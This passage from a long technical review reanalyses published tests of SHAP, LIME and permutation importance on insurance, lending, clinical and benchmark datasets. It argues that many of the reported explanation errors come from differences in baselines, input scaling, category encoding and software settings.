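| Northwest | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.09 ± 0.005 | 3.1% ± 1.0 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.06 ± 0.007 | 60% ± 4.0 |
| Southeast | 0.80 ± 0.09 | 0.07 ± 0.003 | 7.2% ± 2.1 | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.06 ± 0.005 | 59% ± 4.7 |
| Southwest | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.01 | 2.6% ± 1.4 | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.008 | 60% ± 3.7 |

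SHAP and LIME rank the inputs about equally well. LIME comes closer to the predicted probability, but most of its signs are wrong, so it has a red rating in the paper's traffic-light scheme.

None of the three scores measures the size of individual contributions. Unexplained probability depends only on their total, so an explanation that swapped the contributions of age and BMI would get the same score as the correct one. The evidence that SHAP gets sizes wrong comes mainly from individual cases.

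### The 35-year-old in the northwest

Bhaumik and colleagues warn that averages can hide bad individual explanations. In their example, SHAP got the size, order and sign of the contributions wrong for a 35-year-old in the northwest with a BMI of 40 and three children. In a second case, it got the size and order wrong.

A correct SHAP explanation could look like this. Bhaumik and colleagues describe the constant α as the base value when all inputs are zero, which suggests that they measured the true contributions from zero, whereas marginal SHAP measures them from the average. *Predicting medical expenses*, a summary of the same dataset, gives averages of 39.2 for age, 30.7 for BMI and 1.1 for children. The person is therefore 4.2 years younger than average, with a BMI 9.3 points higher and 1.9 more children.

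With those averages as the baseline, SHAP multiplies the age coefficient by −4.2, while the intrinsic explanation multiplies it by 35, so the two contributions have opposite signs whatever the coefficient is. The SHAP contribution is 12% of the size of the intrinsic one for age, 23% for BMI and 64% for children. Because these percentages differ, the ranking of the features by size changes unless their intrinsic contributions were far apart.

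That would mean the published case reflects a difference in baseline rather than a SHAP error. But the same difference would affect everyone else in the test, and the regional averages don't fit that explanation.

### How many people were ranked correctly

With three inputs, an average rank correlation of 0.80 means that SHAP ranked most people's inputs in the correct order. Leaving aside ties, one person's score can only be 1 (the correct order), 0.5 (two neighbouring inputs swapped), −0.5 (one input moved from one end of the ranking to the other) or −1 (the order reversed).

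So anyone whose inputs SHAP misranked scores at most 0.5. For the mean to be 0.80, SHAP must have ranked the inputs perfectly for at least 60% of people, which is the share if the other 40% all score 0.5. The share could be as high as 90% if all the other rankings were reversed. By the same reasoning, LIME ranked the inputs perfectly for at least 84% of people in the northeast, its best region, and at least 44% in the southeast, its worst.

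The variation between repeats suggests that SHAP's share was well above the minimum. If its only mistakes were swaps of neighbouring inputs, the average over 50 people would typically vary by about 0.035 between repeats, but the reported standard deviations are 0.05 to 0.09. Either SHAP got the rankings badly wrong for a few people and right for most, or something else, such as the background data, also changed between repeats.

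### SHAP's missing probability

SHAP's unexplained probability should be zero. With three inputs, KernelSHAP can evaluate all eight sets of known inputs, so its values should add up exactly to the model's log-odds. Yet Bhaumik and colleagues report unexplained probabilities of 0.07 to 0.10 for SHAP, larger than those for LIME, which doesn't guarantee that its values add up to the model's output. SHAP's gaps probably come from how they converted its values back into a probability.

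A wrong base value would produce this result, for instance if they added the SHAP values to the constant α instead of the average output. This mistake is easy to make because Lundberg and Lee's own formula for linear models contains it.

The size of the gap then depends on whether the inputs were standardised. If they were not, the average age alone accounts for at least 0.15 × 39.2, or 5.9, of the difference between α and the average log-odds. Subtracting 5.9 from the log-odds would turn a probability of 0.9 into about 0.02, so the gap would be much larger than 0.10 unless BMI cancelled the effect of age. If the inputs were standardised, zero means average, so α is close to the average log-odds and the gap is small. At a probability of 0.5, a difference of only 0.4 in log-odds produces a gap of 0.10.

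The SHAP software can produce a difference like that by itself. Bhaumik and colleagues ran KernelSHAP in log-odds. One way to do this is with the package's logit setting, which averages the predicted probabilities over the background data before converting to log-odds. If two background people have log-odds of 0 and 4, their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.98. The average probability is 0.74, or log-odds of 1.05, while the average of their log-odds is 2. SHAP values computed with this setting add up to the difference between the predicted log-odds and a base value of 1.05, not 2.

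### SHAP's wrong signs

None of the three inputs is ever negative, and each has a median slightly below its average. If the true contributions were measured from zero and SHAP's from the average, SHAP would give the wrong sign for every value below average, or between 50% and 60% of all signs. (Childless people have a true contribution of zero for children, but even if the test never counted those as errors, at least a third of all signs would be wrong.) SHAP would also give the wrong sign for every value below average if the coefficient's sign were used as the truth. The reported rates are much lower, at 2.6% to 9.2%.

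An unusual background sample would not explain the reported figure of 3.1% wrong signs for the northwest. With truth measured from zero, SHAP gives a 35-year-old the wrong sign for age only if the average age in the background data is above 35. It then also gives the wrong sign to everyone younger than 35, about 40% of people, which makes about 14% of all signs wrong. The share would be even higher if the wrong sign were for BMI or children.

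Assuming that the inputs were standardised fits much better. Both explanations then measure contributions from roughly the average, and they disagree on the sign only for values between their two baselines. For the 35-year-old to get the wrong sign for age, SHAP's baseline would have to be just under 35, about four years below the true average. A quarter of the people are between 27 and 39, which is roughly 2% for each year of age. A four-year shift would therefore reverse the sign for age for about 9% of people. That is 3% of all signs, almost exactly the figure for the northwest.

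A small background sample could cause a shift of that size. OpenML, a repository of datasets, lists the standard deviation of age as 14 years, so the average age of ten randomly chosen people typically differs from the full dataset's average by about 4.4 years, and that of 100 people by 1.4. The package also averages probabilities, which would lower the baseline because more than half of the people have charges above $6,000. In a simplified model with age as the only input, a coefficient of 0.2 and two-thirds of people above the threshold, averaging probabilities moves the baseline from 39 to about 35.

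The variance inflation factors in the paper are some evidence that the inputs were not standardised. These factors measure how well the other inputs predict each one, and Bhaumik and colleagues report 7.5 for age and 7.8 for BMI. They conclude that the two are strongly correlated. But a factor of 7.5 would mean that BMI and number of children account for 87% of the variation in age, which is hard to believe. More likely, the calculation left out the constant term, which is an easy mistake to make in Python. With these averages and standard deviations, that mistake would produce a factor of nearly 7 even if age and BMI were unrelated, but only if the inputs were unstandardised. The inputs were therefore probably still in their original units at that stage, though Bhaumik and colleagues may have standardised them later.

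Correlation couldn't explain the SHAP errors in any case, because KernelSHAP ignores it when filling in missing inputs.

### LIME's wrong signs

LIME's error rate of about 60% is too consistent to be random, because each region's figure is based on 1,500 signs and guessing would give a result within a few points of 50%. LIME also matched the model's probabilities to within 0.06 on average, which would be hard for a regression that had the wrong sign on most inputs. If the test had explained the wrong class (the probability of a claim below $6,000), nearly all the signs would have been wrong.

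Either of two differences in definition would make between 50% and 60% of the signs wrong. The first is LIME's default binning, which gives an input with a positive coefficient a negative number whenever its value falls in one of the lower bins. Compared with coefficients or with contributions measured from zero, LIME's numbers then have the wrong sign for about half of all values. The second applies if Bhaumik and colleagues turned binning off. LIME then returns slopes, which have the same sign for everyone, while contributions measured from the average have the opposite sign for people below the average.

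If SHAP and LIME were both compared with the same intrinsic explanation, SHAP's results make binning the less likely cause of LIME's sign errors. SHAP's low error rate implies that the true contributions were measured relative to roughly the average. LIME with binning also compares each value with the rest of the data, so it would have got nearly all the signs right.

Slopes are also hard to reconcile with the results, because they rank the inputs in nearly the same order for everyone, while contributions measured from the average rank them differently from person to person. LIME's rank correlation of 0.92 in the northeast would then be possible only if each input were several times as strong as the next. The LIME results would be easier to explain if binned LIME had been compared with contributions measured from zero, but that comparison would make half of SHAP's signs wrong. Bhaumik and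 colleagues may have processed the two methods' outputs differently.

### The missing settings

The paper gives too little detail to decide between these explanations. Bhaumik and colleagues name the software packages and specify KernelSHAP on log-odds and LIME with a linear regression. They don't report whether they standardised the inputs, what background data they used, which base value they added to the SHAP values, or whether LIME's binning was on. Their framework includes sensitivity to the background data among the things an audit should check, but they place it outside the scope of the paper.

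Bhaumik and Dey's follow-up repeats the SHAP figures and the northwest case, and concludes that approximate methods such as SHAP can be too unreliable for many customer-facing uses. It also tests a random forest, for which SHAP got no signs wrong. But it compares SHAP with the forest's built-in variable importance, an intrinsic measure that is never negative and so can't show whether SHAP got the direction of an effect right.

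Bhaumik and colleagues could have separated SHAP's errors from differences in definition by comparing KernelSHAP's output with the exact SHAP values. They had the coefficients for every region, so they could have calculated the exact values from the one-line formula for linear models, using the averages of their background data. Both calculations would have used the same baseline, so any difference would have come from the software or its settings.

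## Linear regression, logistic regression and naive Bayes on 40 datasets

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2024), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, tested LIME and SHAP on 40 datasets and three kinds of model, a much larger test than the insurance study. Both methods ranked inputs well on linear regression but often failed on logistic regression and naive Bayes. The failure on logistic regression is odd, because both methods were explaining log-odds and the model is linear on that scale. The published tables suggest that most of this failure comes from how the test defined true importance and handled categorical inputs.

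### How the test worked

The researchers trained linear regressions on 20 datasets with numerical outcomes, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes models on 20 others with categorical outcomes. They standardised the numerical inputs and one-hot encoded the categorical inputs, replacing each with one 0/1 column per category. LIME and KernelSHAP each used 5,000 samples per explanation.

They defined an input's true importance as its term in the model's sum. For linear and logistic regression, this term is the coefficient times the input's value, which gives the contribution relative to an input value of zero.

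Naive Bayes has no coefficients. The Gaussian version, which the researchers used, fits a bell curve to each input within each class and treats the inputs as independent within a class. An input's term compares the heights of the two classes' curves at the case's value:

log-odds of class A = constant + Σ log( height of A's curve at xⱼ / height of B's curve at xⱼ )

In one of the paper's examples, an input's curve is centred on −2 for one class and on 2 for the other, with a variance of about 0.67 for both. An input value of −2 adds 12 to the log-odds of the first class.

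For each test case, the researchers ranked the inputs by the absolute size of their true terms and again by the absolute size of the explanation's numbers. They then averaged the rank correlation between the two rankings over the test set. Because the rankings ignored signs, this measure could not detect when an explanation gave an input the wrong sign. In a blog post about the paper, Rahnama gives 0.7 as the pass mark.

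The third method tested was local permutation importance. It replaces one input's value with the value from each other case in the dataset in turn, and averages the change in the model's output. Unlike SHAP, it does not divide the output among the inputs.

### The scores

The table gives the average rank correlations, with the classification datasets also split by whether they have category inputs.

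| Model and datasets | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, all 20 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, all 20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| – 6 without category inputs | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| – 14 with category inputs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Naive Bayes, all 20 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| – 6 without category inputs | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| – 14 with category inputs | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

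On linear regression, LIME and SHAP passed on every dataset. Their lowest scores were 0.747 and 0.845. On logistic regression, LIME passed on five datasets and SHAP on four, and none of these had category inputs. (The paper's summary table gives somewhat different linear regression averages for LIME and permutation importance, 0.904 and 0.507. The figures here match its per-dataset results.)

Scores also varied widely within a dataset. On Adult, the income dataset, LIME's rank correlations for individual people spanned the full scale. Rahnama and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP need a way to withhold an explanation when it is likely to be wrong.

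The paper also reports cosine similarity, which does depend on signs. On linear regression, SHAP averaged only 0.075 for cosine similarity, compared with 0.92 for rank correlation. The low score is weak evidence that many signs disagreed, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the SHAP values and the true importances both kept their signs.

### Are classifiers harder to explain?

Rahnama and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low scores on classifiers. One is that LIME and SHAP use linear regression to explain predicted probabilities. The other is that logistic regression and naive Bayes have more complex decision boundaries than linear regression.

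Neither reason applies to logistic regression. The researchers had the methods explain log-odds, not probabilities. On that scale, a two-class logistic regression is a linear function of the features, as linear regression is, and the boundary between the classes is flat. LIME and KernelSHAP use only a model's outputs, so they could not distinguish a linear regression from a logistic regression with the same coefficients. The difference in scores must therefore come from the data, the settings or the definition of true importance.

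The second reason applies more strongly to naive Bayes. When an input's distribution is wider in one class than in the other, its term is curved, and so is the decision boundary. But the model is still a sum of one-input terms, so SHAP gives each input exactly its term minus that term's average over the background data.

The researchers also attribute the low scores on two datasets, HR and Titanic, to models that predict poorly. But the true importances in this test come from the model itself, so a poor model should be no harder to explain than a good one. The logistic regression for Haberman, a dataset on survival after breast-cancer surgery, has the lowest accuracy of all, 66%, compared with 78% for HR and 79% for Titanic. Yet LIME scored 0.695 on Haberman, 0.095 on HR and −0.017 on Titanic.

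### Scaling moves the zero point

A better explanation is that the true contributions in this test depend on where each input's zero lies. Shifting an input's zero changes its true contribution, which is the coefficient times the value, but the model's constant offsets the change, so predictions stay the same. SHAP values also stay the same because they depend on the distance between the case and the background data.

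The researchers tried three ways of scaling the numerical inputs, and each puts zero in a different place:

- Standardising puts it at the average.
- Robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the distance between the quartiles, so zero is the median.
- Min-max scaling stretches each input to run from 0 to 1, so zero is the lowest value.

The most detailed figures are in the study's 2021 preprint, by Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues, which covers only the 20 classification datasets. On logistic regression with standardised inputs, the average scores were 0.497 for LIME, 0.396 for SHAP and 0.550 for permutation importance. Robust scaling raised SHAP to 0.618 and lowered LIME to 0.315. Min-max scaling left SHAP almost unchanged at 0.397 and lowered LIME to 0.150. The models' accuracy barely changed with the scaling method.

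The effect is clearest on the six datasets without category inputs:

| Dataset (inputs) | SHAP: standard | SHAP: robust | SHAP: min-max | LIME: standard | LIME: robust | LIME: min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman (3) | 0.377 | 0.961 | 0.360 | 0.740 | 0.364 | −0.219 |
| Banknote (4) | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.708 | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.708 |
| Iris (4) | 0.792 | 0.736 | 0.135 | 0.728 | 0.512 | 0.187 |
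| Pima Indians (8) | 0.856 | 0.985 | 0.554 | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.510 |
| Breast Cancer (30) | 0.833 | 0.977 | 0.665 | 0.811 | 0.737 | 0.513 |
| Spambase (58) | 0.244 | 0.967 | 0.883 | 0.606 | 0.142 | −0.141 |

The Haberman dataset has only three inputs, so KernelSHAP has no sampling error on it. If the mean of the background data had matched the average patient, SHAP would have matched the truth exactly on standardised inputs and scored 1. Instead, it scored 0.377, and it scored 0.961 with zero at the median.

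This suggests that the researchers calculated SHAP values relative to a baseline near the median case. Neither version of the study reports the background data, but SHAP's documentation for KernelSHAP suggests the option of using a single reference value for larger problems, and a row of medians would be a natural choice.

Spambase provides a second check on whether SHAP's reference point was the median. Its features are mainly word frequencies, and most of the words are missing from most emails, so a feature's median is usually also its minimum. If the median was the reference point, SHAP should have scored well with robust and min-max scaling and badly with standardised inputs. It scored 0.967, 0.883 and 0.244 respectively.

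Robust scaling lowered SHAP's score on only one of the six datasets, Iris. This may be because Iris has three classes, and the log-odds of one class against the other two are not generally linear.

The same explanation fits LIME's scores. Default LIME roughly measures each feature's contribution relative to the average, so it should do best when zero is the average and worst when zero is the minimum. Its average scores on the six datasets were 0.75 with standardised inputs, 0.54 with robust scaling and 0.26 with min-max scaling. Robust scaling moved the test's ground truth closer to what SHAP computes and further from what LIME computes.

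The preprint doesn't explain why scaling matters for logistic regression but hardly matters for naive Bayes, where SHAP scored 0.401, 0.401 and 0.414 under the three scalings. This difference also comes from the zero point. A naive Bayes term compares the heights of two curves at the same value, and shifting or stretching the input changes both curves in the same way, so the true contributions don't depend on the scaling.

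They still differ from SHAP values, because a naive Bayes term is zero where the two curves are equally high, whereas SHAP measures from the term's average. In the example with curves centred on −2 and 2, the term for the second class is 6 times the value. If three-quarters of the background cases belong to that class, the average value is 1 and the average term is 6. For a case with a value of 1, the test's true contribution is then 6, but the correct SHAP value is 0.

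### Category inputs and ties

Robust scaling raised SHAP's average from 0.67 to 0.93 on the six datasets without category inputs, but only from 0.28 to 0.49 on the other 14. Scaling the numerical inputs does not change the 0/1 columns, where zero means the case is not in the category. The average of such a column is the share of cases in the category, so it is above zero for any category that occurs in the data.

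Suppose a lender's model has four columns for region, with coefficients of 4 for region A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D, and a quarter of applicants live in each. For an applicant from B:

| Region column | True contribution in this test | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 |
| B | 1 | +0.75 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

SHAP ranks region A first because not living there counts against the applicant, but under the test's definition region A contributes nothing. Both columns are calculated correctly, yet their rank correlation is 0.26.

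LIME is likely to do worse on such columns. For a 0/1 column, LIME by default compares copies that match the applicant's value with copies that don't, so it gives roughly the full coefficient with a plus or minus sign. The absolute sizes are then the same whichever region the applicant lives in.

Ties lower the scores further. In the example, three of the four true contributions are tied at zero. An explanation that gives those three columns different numbers can't get a perfect score, even if it puts B first. If t of the n true contributions are tied and the explanation has no ties, then

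highest possible rank correlation = √( 1 − (t³ − t) / (n³ − n) )

The limit is 0.77 for four regions and 0.52 for one input with ten categories, which is well below the pass mark of 0.7. Real datasets also have numerical inputs, which raise the limit, but Adult has eight categorical inputs and Attrition, a dataset on employees who leave their jobs, has 17.

The researchers' experiment on artificial data supports this account. They started with 40 numerical inputs and converted more and more of them into one-hot columns. The scores of all three methods fell on linear regression as well, which shows that categorical inputs can lower scores even when the model isn't a classifier. The regression datasets in the main test have between 3 and 15 inputs, and the paper lists no categorical inputs for them.

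Even so, baselines and ties probably don't explain all of the low scores. They should weaken the correlation without eliminating it, as in the region example, but all three methods averaged a correlation of almost exactly zero on logistic regression across the 14 datasets with category inputs.

Comparing the two versions of the study suggests that something else changed. On the six datasets without category inputs, permutation importance has the same scores in both versions, to three decimal places. On the other 14, its average on logistic regression fell from 0.48 to 0.03. The naive Bayes model for Insurance, a travel-insurance dataset, went from 95% accuracy on test cases to 7%. The researchers may have encoded the categories differently in the later version, since bell curves fit 0/1 columns badly when a category never occurs in one class and the curve has almost no width. One would also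 expect averages near zero if the columns of the explanations and the true contributions were in different orders, an easy mistake to make when encoding adds columns, but the tables can't show whether that happened.

### KernelSHAP's selection of inputs

KernelSHAP can also drop inputs from an explanation without the user requesting it. According to SHAP's documentation, the old default selected inputs by a statistical criterion, AIC, whenever the samples covered less than 20% of the possible sets of known inputs. With 5,000 samples, this happens when there are 15 or more columns. Dropped inputs get a value of zero, which creates ties.

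This could have affected many of the classification datasets, since one-hot encoding adds columns. But a large number of columns can't have lowered the scores much by itself. With robust scaling, SHAP scored 0.967 on Spambase, which has 58 inputs, and 0.977 on Breast Cancer, which has 30.

Those scores also rule out sampling as the main problem. For an additive model, revealing an input changes the output by the same amount whichever other inputs are known. KernelSHAP's regression can therefore fit the model exactly from a fairly small sample of sets of inputs, and more samples don't change the fit. That would explain why SHAP's scores on linear regression stayed constant at every sample size Rahnama and colleagues tried, a result that surprised them.

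On two of the classification datasets, Donors and Loan, the scores of both LIME and SHAP dropped sharply when the researchers increased the number of samples from 5,000 to 7,000. More samples should bring KernelSHAP closer to the exact Shapley values. If that is why its score fell, the exact Shapley values probably differ from the importances used as ground truth in the test.

Anyone who repeats the test with current software will face a bigger problem, because KernelSHAP has kept only ten inputs by default since version 0.47.0. On Spambase with standardised inputs, an explanation that ranked the top ten inputs perfectly and set the other 48 to zero could score at most 0.66 and would fail.

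### Why permutation importance did so well

In the 2021 results, permutation importance had the highest average rank correlation on both kinds of classifier. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found this surprising, because the method doesn't try to split a prediction into contributions, and they had no good explanation for it.

The formula in their paper provides one. On a linear model, replacing an input's value x with another case's value changes the output by the coefficient times the difference. Averaged over all the cases in the dataset, the change is

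w × (average − x)

This is the marginal SHAP value with its sign reversed, and the test ignored signs. The same holds for any additive model, including naive Bayes on the log-odds scale. Permutation importance, as the paper defines it, therefore computes exact SHAP values here, with the whole dataset as background. Its higher scores are not evidence that additive explanations are better or worse than other kinds.

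The 2024 paper's deletion test gives a similar result. The test replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest with a neutral value, usually the average, and measures how far the prediction moves. On logistic regression, permutation importance averaged 40.7, LIME 36.5 and SHAP 35.8. A method that measures contributions relative to the average should do well on this test, and a version of SHAP that measures them relative to the median should do slightly worse.

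Not all of the permutation scores fit the formula, however. On four of the regression datasets, which simulate a robot arm, permutation importance scored between 0.994 and 0.997, about what the formula predicts for inputs centred on zero. On Haberman it scored only 0.708, although the inputs were standardised. The software may have calculated permutation importance differently from the formula, for instance by averaging the absolute changes.

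Rahnama and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP can't currently be trusted to explain classifiers in high-stakes decisions. Their logistic regression results support a narrower conclusion, that a lender that wants each input's coefficient times its value should calculate it directly. LIME and SHAP with ordinary settings often return something else, especially when the model has categorical inputs.

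### Tests that found closer agreement

Two smaller studies found that SHAP agrees well with logistic regression, and in both the choice of zero mattered less.

In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) trained a logistic regression to predict from hospital admission notes whether a patient would die in hospital. For one patient, they compared the words that actually contributed most to the model's prediction with the words SHAP and LIME ranked highest. SHAP's list differed from the model's by one word, with "coumadin" (a blood thinner) in place of "numbertoken" (a stand-in for any number in the text). LIME's list shared only two words with the model's, "intubated" and "unrespons" (a shortened form of "unresponsive").

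SHAP's near-perfect match is expected for text. Most words are missing from most notes, so their average value is close to zero, and measuring contributions from zero or from the average gives similar results. The two baselines should differ more for something that appears in almost every note. Numbers surely do, so the baselines should differ on the one word that SHAP missed.

Naylor and colleagues attribute LIME's poor result to its known instability. The number of columns may also matter, since a regression on 5,000 copies can't reliably estimate thousands of coefficients. LIME did far better in its developers' own test, but those models used at most ten words per prediction. A single record is also too little to judge how LIME performs on a typical patient.

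The study also shows why it is useful to compare explanations directly with the model, since two indirect measures rated SHAP's approximation above the model's true contributions. Infidelity, a common measure of how badly an explanation predicts changes in the model's output, was slightly lower for SHAP (0.00184) than for the true contributions (0.00192). On a measure of sensitivity to small changes in the text, the true contributions were the least stable of the three, at 1.84, compared with 1.08 for LIME and 0.41 for SHAP.

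Kridel, Dineen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Interpretation and Explainability*, trained a logistic regression on 20,000 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, to predict which loans go bad. They ranked the inputs over the whole dataset in two ways, from the coefficients and from the sum of the absolute SHAP values. Nine of the top ten inputs were the same in both rankings. The initial payment was tenth by coefficients and 18th by SHAP, while one of the loan grades was 13th by coefficients and tenth by SHAP.

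This is an easier test than ranking the inputs for a single borrower. Summing absolute SHAP values over thousands of loans scores each input by the size of its coefficient times its typical distance from the average, which often gives a similar ranking to the coefficients. The overlap between two top-ten lists also doesn't depend on the order within them.

LIME scored high and SHAP scored low on logistic regression in OpenXAI, a benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues that used the model's coefficients alone as the true feature importances. Rahnama and colleagues object that the coefficients are the same for every case, so they shouldn't be used to judge explanations of individual predictions.

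The choice of ground truth makes a large difference on the Adult dataset, which both groups used. LIME scored 0.88 against the coefficients in OpenXAI. Against the coefficient times the value, it scored 0.27 in the 2021 preprint and −0.09 in the 2024 paper. The groups trained their own models and may have used different LIME settings, so the choice of ground truth may not explain the whole gap. But an explanation that correctly reports slopes would do well on the first comparison and could easily fail the second. Rahnama and colleagues' objection is fair for someone who wants to know what drove one person's prediction, but the coefficient is the right number for an applicant who wants to know how much one more year in a job would raise the score.

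## Additive models with and without interactions

A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient. An additive model gives each input a curve instead:

output = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

In an additive model, the curve for age might rise until 40, stay flat until 60 and then fall, which anyone can see on a plot. Because a curve has no single coefficient, tests on additive models compare contributions, meaning the height of each curve at the input's value in the case being explained. In one such test, SHAP recovered the contributions almost perfectly and LIME did badly. Interactions make it harder to define the correct contribution of a single input.

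### Reading the curves

Explainable boosting machines are a popular kind of additive model, available in Microsoft's InterpretML package. The software takes the inputs in turn, fitting small decision trees that each use one input and correct a little of the remaining error. The trees for each input add up to a step-shaped curve. The software can then add terms for selected pairs of inputs, which users can view as heat maps. For yes-or-no outcomes, all the terms add up to the log-odds.

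Without pair terms, marginal SHAP follows the curves exactly. As with naive Bayes, each input gets its own term minus that term's average over the background data:

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ

Bordt and von Luxburg tested KernelSHAP, with its default settings, on an additive InterpretML model of US commuting data. For one input, a code for the area where a person works, the plotted SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. The curve was a step function, so SHAP does not require the model to be smooth near the case being explained.

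LIME has trouble with curves because it fits a straight line. Suppose one of a model's 13 inputs, x, contributes x² to the output and is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At x = 2, the contribution is 4 and the curve's slope is also 4. Without binning and with the default kernel width, LIME returns a slope of about 0.48, because its neighbourhood covers most of the data, where the curve falls about as much as it rises. Multiplying this slope by x gives a contribution of 0.96 instead of 4. If contributions are measured from their average, the correct value is 3 and LIME's is still 0.96.

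### Aligning the definitions

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested SHAP and LIME on additive models after converting all explanations to a common definition. They define the true contributions as the values of the terms in the model's sum, and they object to earlier tests that compared SHAP values with coefficients.

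In the lender's example from the first section, the true contributions of the applicant's job years and customer years are 6 and 5, but SHAP gives −2 and +4. Carmichael and Scheirer convert the SHAP values by adding back the average of each true term over SHAP's background data. The averages here are 8 and 1, so the conversion recovers the true contributions exactly (−2 + 8 = 6 and 4 + 1 = 5).

They ran LIME without binning the inputs, divided its coefficients by the inputs' standard deviations, and multiplied the results by the case's input values. For the applicant, this again gives 6 and 5.

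Carmichael and Scheirer mainly report cosine distance, which treats each list of contributions as an arrow and measures the angle between the two arrows. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. It ignores overall size, so doubling every contribution in a list doesn't change it. Without the conversion, the correct SHAP explanation of the applicant would be 0.77 from the true contributions.

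Interactions need another step because SHAP gives one number per input, while an interaction term depends on several inputs. The matching procedure links all terms that share an input and compares totals within each linked group. For example, if a model has one term for input 1 and a joint term for inputs 2 and 3, the procedure compares SHAP's number for input 1 with the first term, and the sum of SHAP's numbers for inputs 2 and 3 with the joint term.

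### The results on real data

Carmichael and Scheirer fitted additive models built from smooth curves, and neural networks with a separate small network for each term. They used data on Boston house prices, reoffending by defendants in Florida (COMPAS) and home-equity credit (HELOC). They also trained an image network on shrunken pictures of handwritten digits. The table gives average cosine distances from the true contributions.

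| Data | Model | SHAP | LIME | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Additive curves | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.340 |
| Housing | Additive network | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS | Additive curves | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS | Additive network | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.328 |
| Credit | Additive curves | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.795 |
| Credit | Additive network | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.761 |
| Digits | Image network | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.660 |

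The formula predicts SHAP's near-zero distances, because SHAP subtracts the average of each term and the conversion adds the same average back. The result confirms that KernelSHAP computes SHAP values accurately on these models. It also supports the view that SHAP scored much worse in tests without such a conversion, like those on logistic regression in the previous section, largely because those tests defined importance differently than SHAP does.

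LIME's distances probably exaggerate its errors. Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another changes no prediction, so a model's predictions don't determine the height of each curve. The conversion gives every SHAP curve its correct height, but it doesn't do this for LIME. The paper describes no such correction for partial dependence either.

Partial dependence sets one input to the case's value in every row of the data and averages the model's outputs. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, explain that it recovers the curves of an additive model, but its results need centring before they are added up. The housing and COMPAS models had almost no interactions, so the large distances for partial dependence on those models probably come mostly from the missing centring.

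This doesn't explain all of LIME's errors. One input in the housing data is derived from the share of Black residents in a town. LIME captured this input's average contribution to the network's predictions but missed how the contribution varied. LIME's typical error was 3.04 times the interquartile range of the true contributions, compared with 0.13 for SHAP. Someone who used LIME to check how the network treated race would have been misled.

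Averages also hide bad cases for SHAP. In the worst explanation of the image network, SHAP, like every other method, gave some contributions the wrong sign.

### Why errors grew with interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 formulas with 2 to 1,024 inputs and interactions among up to three inputs. Every method's errors grew with the number of inputs and with the number and size of the interactions. SHAP did best overall. LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP, partly because its altered copies fell outside the range where some formulas are defined. LIME seemed to improve with more inputs because the large formulas it could explain were the simpler ones.

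Interactions can't cause errors in exact SHAP values under this scoring, because the matching puts all interacting inputs in the same group. Within a group, exact SHAP values add up to the group's output minus its average, and the conversion adds the average back, so the distance should be zero however complicated the interaction is.

The growing errors must come from estimation or from how the software's output was processed. For a model without interactions, KernelSHAP can recover the exact values from a small sample of sets of known inputs. With interactions, the effect of revealing an input depends on which others are known, so the estimate can depend on which sets KernelSHAP sampled. It may then give one group too much credit and another too little, even though the total is correct.

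One of the paper's own examples is hard to explain by sampling. The formula is

x₁ + e^x₄ + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁

and the SHAP total for the two inputs moves further from the truth as one of them approaches zero. But the example has only four inputs, two of them unused, so KernelSHAP can evaluate all 16 sets. A mismatched baseline would shift every total by the same amount. A fault in the software or in the later processing seems more likely than a failure of Shapley values.

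Because the scoring uses group totals, it also can't show whether SHAP divides an interaction sensibly between the inputs involved.

### Dividing a product

Take the model f = x₁ × x₂ and a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. The inputs are independent and each averages 1. The average output is then:

- 1 with neither input known
- 2 with only x₁ known
- 3 with only x₂ known
- 6 with both known

Revealing x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 2. Revealing x₂ adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 3. The two values sum to 5, which is the model's output of 6 minus its average output of 1.

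Neither value belongs to one input alone. The general formula for x₁ in this example is

φ₁ = ½ (x₁ − 1)(x₂ + 1)

In a model without interactions, an input's SHAP value depends only on that input's own value and the background data. Interactions can make it depend on other inputs too. In one model with an interaction, when x₁ is fixed at 2, its SHAP value is 2 if x₂ is 3, 0 if x₂ is −1, and −1 if x₂ is −3.

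Splitting the output into separate and joint effects shows what SHAP does. The average output is 1, x₁ adds 1 on its own, x₂ adds 2 on its own, and the remaining 2 comes from the interaction, (2 − 1) × (3 − 1). SHAP gives each input half of the interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that it always divides interactions evenly:

φᵢ = own effect + ½ of each pair effect + ⅓ of each three-way effect + …

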